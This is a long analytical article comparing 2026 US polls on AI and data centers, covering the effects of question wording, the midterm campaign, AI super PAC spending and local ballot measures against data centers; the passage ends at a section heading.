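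There are reasons to be careful with the comparison. "In the US" includes the respondent's own town, so some people may have pictured a nearby site when they answered the national question. A question about a data center in another state would be a cleaner test. If the same people answered both questions, some may have tried to give consistent answers, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. People can also oppose a distant data center out of self-interest, because one that strains a shared power grid can raise bills far away.

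Other surveys found different gaps between national and local opposition. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that in late August, 51% of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 20% said they were good. National opposition was about 14 points lower than local opposition, but 29% took neither side on the national question. Among those who took a side, 72% said "bad", compared with 69% on the October poll's national question.

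The gap was reversed in the June poll that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Reuters, in which 64% rejected rapid building and 57% would oppose a local data center. The word "rapid" probably put off some people who would accept slower building. The size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on wording, but in all three surveys more than half of adults were negative about building data centers in general.

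Alexander Theodoridis, who co-directs the UMass Poll at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, suggested instead that many Americans "may not oppose data centers per se" but don't want one in their backyard. He cited the reasons people gave in their own words in an August survey. About half of the responses concerned natural resources, local disruption or utility bills, and 13% concerned distrust of AI and the industry.

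Someone who worries about fresh water, farmland or fossil fuels can object to a data center a thousand miles away, so those reasons are less local than they seem. The October poll tests Theodoridis's reading more directly because its question covered the whole country, and the result counts against that reading.

The poll fits better with his colleague Jesse Rhodes's argument that opposition to data centers is not a stand-in for fear of AI. In October, 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 66% opposed new data centers, so at least 9% opposed them without calling AI bad. At least 12% called AI good for society but did not support building more data centers.

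### The UMass and CNBC questions

The UMass survey asked people whether they supported or opposed "an artificial intelligence data center in your local community". Unlike the October poll, it let them answer "neither support nor oppose". Of those surveyed, 11% supported one, 65% opposed it and 24% chose the neutral answer.

A CNBC poll of voters in October had nearly the same result. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 13% supported an AI data center near their home and 63% opposed one, leaving 24% who did neither.

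Democrats were about as negative in the CNBC and UMass polls as in ABC's. In CNBC's poll, 80% opposed a nearby data center and 4% supported one. In UMass's, 76% were opposed and 7% were in support. Republicans were less sure, with 52% opposed, 18% in support and 30% neutral in UMass's poll. In CNBC's, 24% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters supported one.

Even MAGA supporters leaned against having a data center nearby. CNBC found that 29% of them would support one within 10 miles of their home and 40% would oppose it. In the UMass poll, 25% of the strongest MAGA supporters were in favor and 42% were opposed. Yet nearly 55% of the MAGA supporters in CNBC's poll wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. So at least a quarter of them wanted development to continue but did not support a data center near their home.

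In October, 53% of MAGA Republicans supported building data centers nationally, while 25% to 29% supported building them locally in the other polls. Much of that drop may come from the polls' different answer options rather than from objections to building nearby. At most 47% of MAGA Republicans opposed building nationally in October, and about 46% must have opposed a local data center if other Republicans opposed one as often as independents did (76%). The local figure is only an estimate because ABC's article doesn't give the actual one, but it gives no sign of a large gap.

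### Why support varies more than opposition

In the UMass, CNBC and October polls, opposition to new local data centers ranged only from 63% to 72%, while support ranged from 11% to perhaps 25% or more. The table also includes earlier surveys by Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Its last column excludes respondents who took neither side.

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neither side | Opposed, among those who took a side |
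|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 21% | 49% | 30% | 70% |
| Gallup, March | 27% | 71% | 2% | 72% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 14% | 61% | 25% | 81% |
| UMass, August | 11% | 65% | 24% | 86% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 28% at most | 72% | – | 72% or more |
| CNBC, October | 13% | 63% | 24% | 83% |

The main reason is that few supporters feel strongly. People firmly against a data center will say so whatever the other options are, while those who merely wouldn't mind one will probably choose "neither" if offered it. Gallup and UMass both reported how strongly people felt, so their results show where the neutral answers came from. Gallup's figures for support are from The Washington Times (2026).

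| Answer | Gallup, March (two sides only) | UMass, August (neutral answer offered) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 48% | Nearly half |
| Oppose, but not strongly | 23% | About 17% |
| Neither | – | 24% |
| Support, but not strongly | 20% | 6% |
| Strongly support | 7% | 5% |

Strong support and strong opposition were almost the same in the two polls. Mild opposition was about 6 points lower in UMass's poll, while mild support was 14 points lower, leaving very little.

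Some of that drop was a real change of opinion, since the polls were five months apart and opposition was growing. UMass's August results allow a closer comparison, since the October poll came less than two months later. If opinion didn't change in between, 7 points of the 24% who were neutral in the UMass poll would have opposed a data center when they had to pick a side, and the other 17 points would have supported one or skipped the question. By this estimate, as many as seven in ten of the neutral group leaned toward accepting a data center.

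In the spring, Annenberg's neutral option drew people from both sides in proportion to their numbers. By the summer, strong opposition had grown and fewer people were neutral. Many of those who had been leaning against data centers had apparently made up their minds, leaving mostly those who didn't object much in the middle.

This may also be why Gallup's 71% in March and the October poll's 72% are almost identical, even though opposition grew between Annenberg's two surveys. By the summer, people who would have opposed a data center in March if they had to choose may have been opposing one without having to choose. The match could be partly luck, because Gallup and Ipsos used different samples and Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers.

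Only about one adult in eight supports a local data center when given the option to stay neutral. Perhaps another one in eight would go along with a company's plan to build one, but these people are unlikely to defend it at a public meeting.

Polls differ on how many Americans oppose local data centers. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 65% of 3,200 adults opposed one, in line with the UMass result. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, had a lower figure. Politico's October poll had the lowest, with half of Americans opposed to a data center within three miles of their home.

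The answer options are a more likely cause of Politico's lower figure, because 36% of people had taken neither side when Politico asked in January. Distance can't explain the gap, since Politico's three miles is much closer than CNBC's 10 and should have produced more opposition. Politico's figure had still risen by 22 points since January, so its poll shows the same trend as the others, though at a different level.

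## How other autumn surveys asked about AI, and why their figures differ

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of US adults for Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems. The October poll is the only one of the five from the autumn. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the negative share ranged from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%.

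| Survey (2026) | What it asked about AI | Negative | Middle option | Positive | Negative lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 22–28 | More concerned or more excited about its growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 43 |
| Gallup, May 4–11 | More harm than good, or more good than harm | 39% | 52% | 9% | 30 |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | Positive or negative impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 21 |
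| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | More harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% | None | 34% | 21 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9–13 | Good or bad for society | 57% | None | 42% | 15 |

Roser used Quinnipiac University's March poll, although a newer one had come out on September 30. The choice makes little difference. In the September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm.

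He left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

### What a middle option does

A middle option lowers the percentages on both sides, because many people with mixed feelings choose it. In a group of 100 people, for example, 20 might firmly believe AI is bad for society, 6 might firmly believe it is good, and 74 might have mixed feelings. If everyone has to pick a side and the 74 split evenly, 57 say bad and 43 say good. If the pollster also offers "equally good and bad", 50 of the 74 choose it and the other 24 split evenly, 32 say bad and 18 say good. With the same opinions, "bad" leads by 14 points both times, but its share is a third larger than that of "good" without the middle option and almost twice as large with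 it.

Real middle options seem to take more answers from the positive side, unlike the one in this example, which takes equally from both. In Roser's five surveys, negative answers led by 21 to 43 points with a middle option and by 15 to 21 points without one. The neutral answer in the UMass poll on data centers apparently had the same effect.

The questions differ in other ways too, so the middle option can't explain all of the difference in the results. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it will do more good than harm. The results by age suggest that concern and expected harm are different things. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be more concerned than excited, at 59%, compared with 55% of those under 30. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the country that same summer,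 the oldest group was the least negative, at 30%, and the youngest was the most negative, at 47%.

In Pew's surveys, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It rose by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026, while Gallup's harm figure rose by 8 and Quinnipiac's by 11. But Gallup's figure had fallen before that, so Gallup's and Pew's are both about where they were in 2023.

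Even the wording of the middle option can matter. In January, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 adult citizens about AI's effects on society. 26% said the effects would be very or somewhat positive, and 18% chose "neither positive nor negative". In March, when the middle option was "equally positive and negative", 27% chose it and the positive share was only 16%. By the start of April, YouGov (2026) was using "neither" again, and the positive share was 31%.

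Opinion is unlikely to have halved and then doubled in three months. "Equally positive and negative" describes mixed feelings well, while "neither" suggests that AI will have little effect, which few people believe. The other answers also changed. The positive answers in March were "mostly" and "entirely" positive, and "mostly positive" is a stronger claim than "somewhat positive".

YouGov asked about AI's effects on society again on November 5, two days after the midterms, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). The wording matches January's apart from the abbreviation "AI", so the January and April results are better baselines than the March result or the October poll's 57%.

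The effect is largest when few people have a firm opinion, as on which party would handle AI better. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of registered voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In that month's poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, which allowed "neither" and "both equally" as answers, 19% chose the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. Both polls found a close contest, but only the second showed that most people preferred neither party.

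### How to read "57% say bad"

The October poll offered no middle option, so the 57% who chose "bad" may include people who had not firmly decided that AI was bad for society. YouGov's March question, which also asked about society, is the closest match with a middle option, and 47% gave a negative answer. If the October poll had offered a middle option, "bad" would probably still have led, but perhaps without a majority.

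The 42% who said "good" would probably have shrunk much more. The positive share was 16% in YouGov's March poll and no higher than 18% in any of Roser's surveys with a middle option. The October poll is best read as showing a fairly large camp against AI but not a large one for it, since most of the people who said "good" lean toward AI without much enthusiasm.

Strong opinions depend less on the answer options. In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one. In the October poll, 17% chose "extremely bad" and 2% chose "extremely good". Both of Annenberg's figures may be higher because "very" is a milder word than "extremely".

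Leaving out a middle option may also widen the gap between the parties. In the October poll, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to call AI bad. According to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. In Annenberg's survey, the gap was 5 points, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans negative. But among Annenberg respondents who took a side, 73% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were negative, a gap of 11 points. So the middle option could account for about half of the difference between Annenberg's party gap and the October poll's. The September dispute between Trump and the AI companies may account for some of the rest, because it came after both summer surveys.

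### Navigator's near-even result

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), a poll conducted from October 1 to 5, fits poorly with these findings. It reported that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Ipsos began its interviews for the October poll four days after Navigator finished.

Navigator asked people for their opinion of AI itself, not of its effect on society, so someone who likes using a chatbot might well answer "favorable" and still call AI bad for society. Navigator's even split resembles the October poll's result on AI's effect on people personally, which was 50% good and 49% bad.

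Fox News' April poll helps test this explanation because it also asked registered voters whether their opinion of AI was favorable. It found 43% favorable and 54% unfavorable. Among people who gave an opinion, 56% were unfavorable in Fox's poll and 49% in Navigator's, while 58% said "bad" in the October poll. Fox's result is much closer to October's than to Navigator's, so the word "favorable" can explain only a small part of the difference.

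The type of respondent also explains little of the difference. Navigator interviews about 1,000 registered voters for each poll, according to Navigator Research's *Healthcare and MAHA* (2026), while the October figures are for all adults. Registered voters tend to be older, and older people were less negative in October, but correcting for age in the October poll moved its result by only about half a point.

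Another possibility is that Navigator reached too many people who like AI. It doesn't seem to have reached too many AI users, since 22% of its respondents said they never used AI, about the same as the 21% in Annenberg's summer survey who had not used it in the past month. But its respondents were less critical of Trump's handling of AI than those in the October poll, and the option of giving no rating explains only part of that difference. Trump's supporters are also more favorable to AI, so a sample that leaned somewhat toward them would be both more favorable to AI and less critical of his handling of it.

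Timing may explain why Navigator's figures improved between September and October. Its September poll was taken in the month when AI executives called for a slowdown, and YouGov also found concern rising quickly that month. Its October poll began two days after the companies signed their safety commitments at the White House. Republicans, who had the most reason to find Trump's role reassuring, went from 47% favorable and 48% unfavorable to 54% and 39%, almost back to the 55% and 38% of December 2025.

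There are two reasons to doubt this story. Most of Navigator's respondents had heard little or nothing about Trump's moves, and 83% were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, whose essay had started the debate about a slowdown. Quinnipiac's results on harm in daily life also barely changed between March and September, so they show no sign of a slump from which opinion could recover.

Chance could also account for some of the improvement. The unfavorable lead of 9 points in September became a favorable lead of 1 point in October. With about 1,000 respondents in each poll, the margin of error on that 10-point change is about 8 points before accounting for weighting. Weighting commonly produces a design effect above 1.4, which would raise the margin above 10 points. The largest reported change, a 22-point swing among men aged 55 and over, is probably based on about 200 people in each poll and has a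 margin of error of around 18 points.

Timing can't explain the gap between Navigator's poll and the October poll, because opinion would have had to worsen sharply within about a week, ending up about where it had been in the spring. The makeup of Navigator's sample is the better explanation, though the question wording also contributed. Napolitan's December 2025 survey also found a near-tie when it asked whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, according to Napolitan News Service (2025). Naming a popular product probably made people think of a tool they use rather than of lost jobs or data centers.

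### Why 73% can worry about survival when 33% see a high risk

Quinnipiac University's September poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the October poll, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. The two results are compatible despite the 40-point difference.

Much of the difference comes from how many answers each figure includes. The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned, while the October poll's 33% covers only the highest level of risk. The 38% is the closer match, and it is only 5 points higher.

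Saying yes to Quinnipiac's question also meant agreeing with a much weaker claim. Like Politico's question that month, it was about what AI could do, and AI could threaten human survival without causing extinction. If the two samples represent the same public, at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not see a high risk of extinction.

Some of the 73% may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own.

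Roser wrote that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading of the 73% if "a risk" means any risk at all. Some of the 25% who were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, may also see a small risk but have more pressing worries.

### Slower, but not stopped

Surveys agree more closely on the pace of AI than on whether it is good or bad. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans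 (54%) said "too fast".

The figure had been almost the same in February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%, with 19% saying the pace was about right, 2% too slow and 16% not sure. The similar figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same through the hacking and the executives' warnings. Hardly anyone in AP-NORC's poll lacked an opinion, so some of the people Pew counted as unsure would have had to choose an answer there. Opinion was stable if none of them would have said "too fast", but if many would have, the share who thought AI was moving too fast may have fallen since February.

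An answer of "too fast" also doesn't show what people want done about AI's pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about AI's scientific uses but more pessimistic than optimistic overall. CBS conducted its May poll on AI with YouGov, using respondents from an opt-in panel (YouGov, 2026). If CBS used the same panel in September, its result needs support from a random sample.

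Quinnipiac's September poll gave people four options for what US AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. The other 23% chose one of the faster options or gave no answer.

Politico's September poll found 48% in favor of a pause. Its main alternative was to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits, so people who wanted slower progress had no answer that matched their view. A "slow down" option works much like a middle option, drawing some people who would otherwise choose a pause over continuing as before. The 30% is a better estimate of how many people prefer a halt to every alternative, while the 48% is a better estimate of how many would accept one if the only other choice were to continue.

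Support for safety rules was higher still. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Few people object to "safety standards" in principle, so the figure probably overstates support for any particular law. But the question did mention slower development, and that seems to have put off few people. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down.

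## AI and data centers in the midterm campaign and the vote

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure on the subject, and they gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Most of the local measures were only about data centers, so they tested opinion directly, unlike the races for Congress, in which people also voted based on party, prices and their views of Trump.

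### What the candidates argued

Trump told communities that data centers would make them rich. He wrote on Truth Social that the only reason to refuse one was a wish to end up "backwards and poor", and he promised "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). These promises addressed what towns would gain, but not worries about electricity bills or water. He also argued that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead of China in AI, but fewer than half of adults in AP-NORC's September poll considered competing with China extremely or very important.

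Campaigns spent over $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. If the two parties paid for nearly all of the ads, Democrats spent at least $285 million.

Democrats often linked data centers to the rising cost of living but proposed different remedies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) described the positions of several winners. James Talarico, elected senator in Texas, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, elected governors of Georgia and Maine, both called for a pause in construction. Abdul El-Sayed,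 Michigan's new senator, supported federal regulation and a local moratorium in a township fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Labor unions, usually Democratic allies, were generally more favorable to data centers because of the construction jobs.

Several Republicans broke with Trump. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early advocate of data centers, introduced a bill to make operators cover the electricity and water costs that the centers add. Dawn Vogel, a Republican local supervisor, backed a moratorium and said the issue was about the best use of land and natural resources, not party.

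David Crowley, the Democrat who won Wisconsin's race for governor, at first opposed any moratorium on data centers. Under pressure from his Republican opponent, he came to support both a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

### The races in Texas and Ohio

Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Texas Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept* (Stanciuc, 2026). She promised a moratorium lasting until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

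Abbott had already slowed data center construction by then. In August he ordered the audit that paused projects waiting for a grid connection, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Texans therefore chose between him and a challenger who wanted new laws before construction resumed, so Hinojosa's victory is weak evidence of how many of them want data centers.

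Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory. He said ranchers everywhere worried about their dwindling water supplies. He may be right about his own race, but Democrats generally did unusually well in Texas. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reports that the party had not won a statewide election there since 1994. Talarico's campaign focused on everyday costs and the influence of wealthy donors.

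In Ohio, former senator Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) describes an August memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The memo is better evidence than Brown's ads that the issue was hurting Husted, since Republican strategists had less reason than Brown to exaggerate the damage. Husted's bill on electricity and water costs evidently did not protect him from the attack.

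### Spending by AI groups and their opponents

Much of the AI industry's political money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about a fifth of what campaigns spent on television ads mentioning data centers.

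The money came from two networks with opposing aims:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

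Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans, so the spending was partly a contest between AI companies. Describing the $79 million total as "industry money" would hide that.

The largest fight was over AI regulation, in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety bill. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

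That race accounted for about 42% of the two networks' primary spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept, put the total for the primaries at $50.7 million and the amount spent for or against Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

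The AI super PACs mostly avoided close races in the fall. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where money can earn a future lawmaker's goodwill but seldom changes who wins.

The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans usually lost close races that night, with or without help from AI money, so the results can't show what effect the spending had, if any. Sam Altman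 had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The local ballot measures

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states and that voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. Lundry, who built a website to track the measures, counted 47 in 10 states and found that the side favoring restrictions won 46. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio and a single loss for the side favoring restrictions, in Harwood, North Dakota.

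Across Lundry's 47 measures, voters cast roughly 260,000 votes, 73% of them for restrictions. The table uses his averages for each type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restrictions | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% | Not binding |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% | Overturns a rezoning or an agreement |
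| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% | Prohibits new data centers |
| Moratorium (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% | Halts them temporarily |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% | Prohibits large data centers |
| Rule on procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% | Adds a step before approval |
| Condition on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% | Requires a developer to post a bond |

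Voters in 18 Ohio communities decided 21 measures, four of them in Wilmington, and all 21 went against data centers, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). Wilmington's city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on each of the four rezoning decisions. About 80% voted to overturn them. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, but the votes canceled zoning that another developer could have used. In Ashville, about 80% of voters overturned the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant.

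Eight Ohio cities and villages banned data centers above 25 megawatts by amending their charters. A charter is a local constitution, so a council can't simply repeal the ban. According to AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026), support ranged from 60.7% in Oregon, a city near Toledo, to 82.45% in Granville. The Ohio threshold is half that of New York's order, which starts at 50 megawatts.

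These eight bans had very different practical effects:

- In Oregon, Vantage Data Centers dropped its proposal within two days of the vote.
- In Granville, nobody had proposed a data center, and the organizers called their measure largely symbolic.
- In Trenton, an 18-building Amazon site lies outside the city limits, where the ban doesn't apply. Local news outlets disagreed about whether it covers a smaller data center already under construction inside the city.
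- In Piqua, the city had already signed development and utility agreements with Meta, and it was unclear whether the ban could stop that project.

Meta's planned data center in Piqua would cost $1 billion and use up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times the new limit. Voters there also recalled officials who had supported the project. Ali (2026), in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*, reported that they were three commissioners, while Stanciuc wrote that they were the mayor and two commissioners. The two accounts are consistent if the mayor sits on the commission.

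Larger places voted the same way. In Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000, 83% voted to lock in an existing ban, with some ballots still uncounted. In Morgan County, Illinois, where more than 10,000 people voted, 88% supported restrictions. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter.

### Harwood and the wording of the measures

In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. The rule would have covered data centers, but the ballot didn't mention them. The vote kept the existing approval process but didn't approve a data center. A resident could have opposed the rule because it would also have slowed a factory or a grain plant.

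Other votes on procedure were close too. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% voted to require a public vote on big developments. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, a developer wanted to put a data center on the site of a former power plant, and the township could influence the decision only if it adopted zoning. Of 627 voters, 53% voted for zoning.

Lundry concluded that using the words "data center" on the ballot mattered. Support for restrictions averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words and 64% in the nine that didn't. But Harwood accounts for a good part of that difference, since the other eight averaged about 69%. The provisions of the measures without the words also varied from town to town, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from people's views of zoning and public hearings.

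The restrictions won 73% of the vote, almost the same as the 72% of adults who opposed a local data center in the October poll. The match is partly coincidence, because neither the towns nor their voters were a random sample. Many towns held a vote only after residents had organized against data centers, and people with strong views are more likely to notice a local measure or turn out for it. The results do show that opponents will act on what they tell pollsters, and that in these towns they easily outvoted the people who might tolerate a data center.

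A Stockton University survey of New Jersey voters, which Lundry cites, found that opposition to data centers depended heavily on location. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. The 25-point gap between national and local opposition is much larger than the 6-point gap in the October poll. One state doesn't represent the whole country, and 20% of those voters took neither side on the national question. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that "not in my backyard" sentiment matters as little everywhere as the October poll suggests.

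### The result for Congress and the October poll

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They also took the Senate. With some races still undecided on election night, they had 53 of its 100 seats, including two independents who side with them.

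In the October poll, Democrats led the House vote by 8 points among likely voters, 52% to 44%. By December 2, with more votes counted, they led the national House vote by 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). The poll underestimated their lead by about 6 points.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole miss. With 2,032 registered voters and a design effect of 1.07, the margin of error on an 8-point lead is about 4.4 points. Weighting people by how likely they were to vote would have widened that margin, but the weights would have had to roughly double the variance to bring it to 6 points. The 4% who named neither party can't account for the whole miss either, because the lead would have been 12 points even if they had all voted Democratic.

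Other polls also underestimated the Democrats' margin. Political Wire's *Democrats Heading for a Wave Election in the House* (2026) reported that CNN's average of polls had Democrats ahead by 9 points in late October. The similar errors suggest a common cause, such as a late move toward the Democrats or higher turnout among their supporters than pollsters expected. Polls and the national vote also measure slightly different things. A poll asks everyone to choose between the parties, but in some districts only one party has a candidate, which can add to that party's national total.

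The miss has little bearing on the AI results. A sample with 3 percentage points too many Republicans and 3 too few Democrats would roughly account for the miss, but correcting that mix would raise the share calling AI bad for society by only half a point. The AI questions also covered all adults, including those who didn't vote.

### Whether data centers changed votes

In exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed having a data center in their community, both nationally and in every closely contested Senate state, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The table compares the national exit poll figures, as Lundry gives them, with those from the October poll.

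| Group | Opposed among adults, October poll | Opposed among voters, CBS exit poll |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 76% |
| Democrats | 81% | 87% |
| Independents | 76% | 78% |
| Republicans | 58% | 62% |

Opposition was higher in the exit poll among all three groups, so higher Democratic turnout doesn't fully explain the difference. Voters may be more opposed than nonvoters, or opposition may have grown in the last weeks of the campaign. The gaps are small enough that differences in method could also explain them.

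NBC News' exit poll also found 76% opposed, but it may have used the same interviews, since American television networks have long shared them for their exit polls. The Associated Press's own survey of voters found about three-quarters opposed.

It is much harder to tell whether this opposition changed anyone's vote. In the NBC poll, 56% said AI and data centers had been a major or crucial factor when they chose a candidate for Congress, including 23% who said "crucial". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used such figures to argue that data centers were a top issue. But voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and most named several. Government corruption was a major or crucial factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%.

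An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot suggests that questions like NBC's produce inflated figures. In an October 29 survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

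The 24-point difference is far outside the margin of error, which is about 4 points before weighting. Apparently, many people will say a subject mattered at least a little if the question assumes it did, but not if they are first asked whether it mattered at all. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the sample was split at random, so the difference between the halves is hard to dismiss.

When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, only 3% named data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15. Even if all of those people had switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of data centers, they would account for only 6 points of the Democrats' 14-point national margin. This is an extreme case, since many of them would have voted Democratic anyway. But data centers could also have influenced undecided voters who considered another issue more important, so the share of people affected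 could have been higher than 3%.

Party loyalty is the strongest evidence that data centers had a limited effect on the vote. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The results in Ohio also suggest a limited effect. Local restrictions there usually won by wide margins, while Brown beat Husted statewide by about five points. Many people in those towns probably voted for both the restrictions and Husted.

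The issue may nonetheless have mattered in close races. An exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). In the October poll, Democrats led by only 7 points on which party people trusted to handle AI. The two polls covered different subjects and different voters, so they don't show that the Democrats' lead grew, but Democrats may well have had a bigger advantage on data centers than on AI. Neither lead shows that the issue won Democrats votes. None of these surveys followed the same voters through the campaign, which would be the best way to see whether anyone changed sides.

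Lundry's explanation is that the election was about affordability, and data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against. TrueDot's figures give this some support. Asked what worried them about data centers, 23% of people named higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. But most people named something other than bills, so affordability can't be the whole explanation. More people said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the data centers themselves (23%). In Wilmington and Ashville, voters were overruling local officials as well as developers.

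### What the winners and the companies promised

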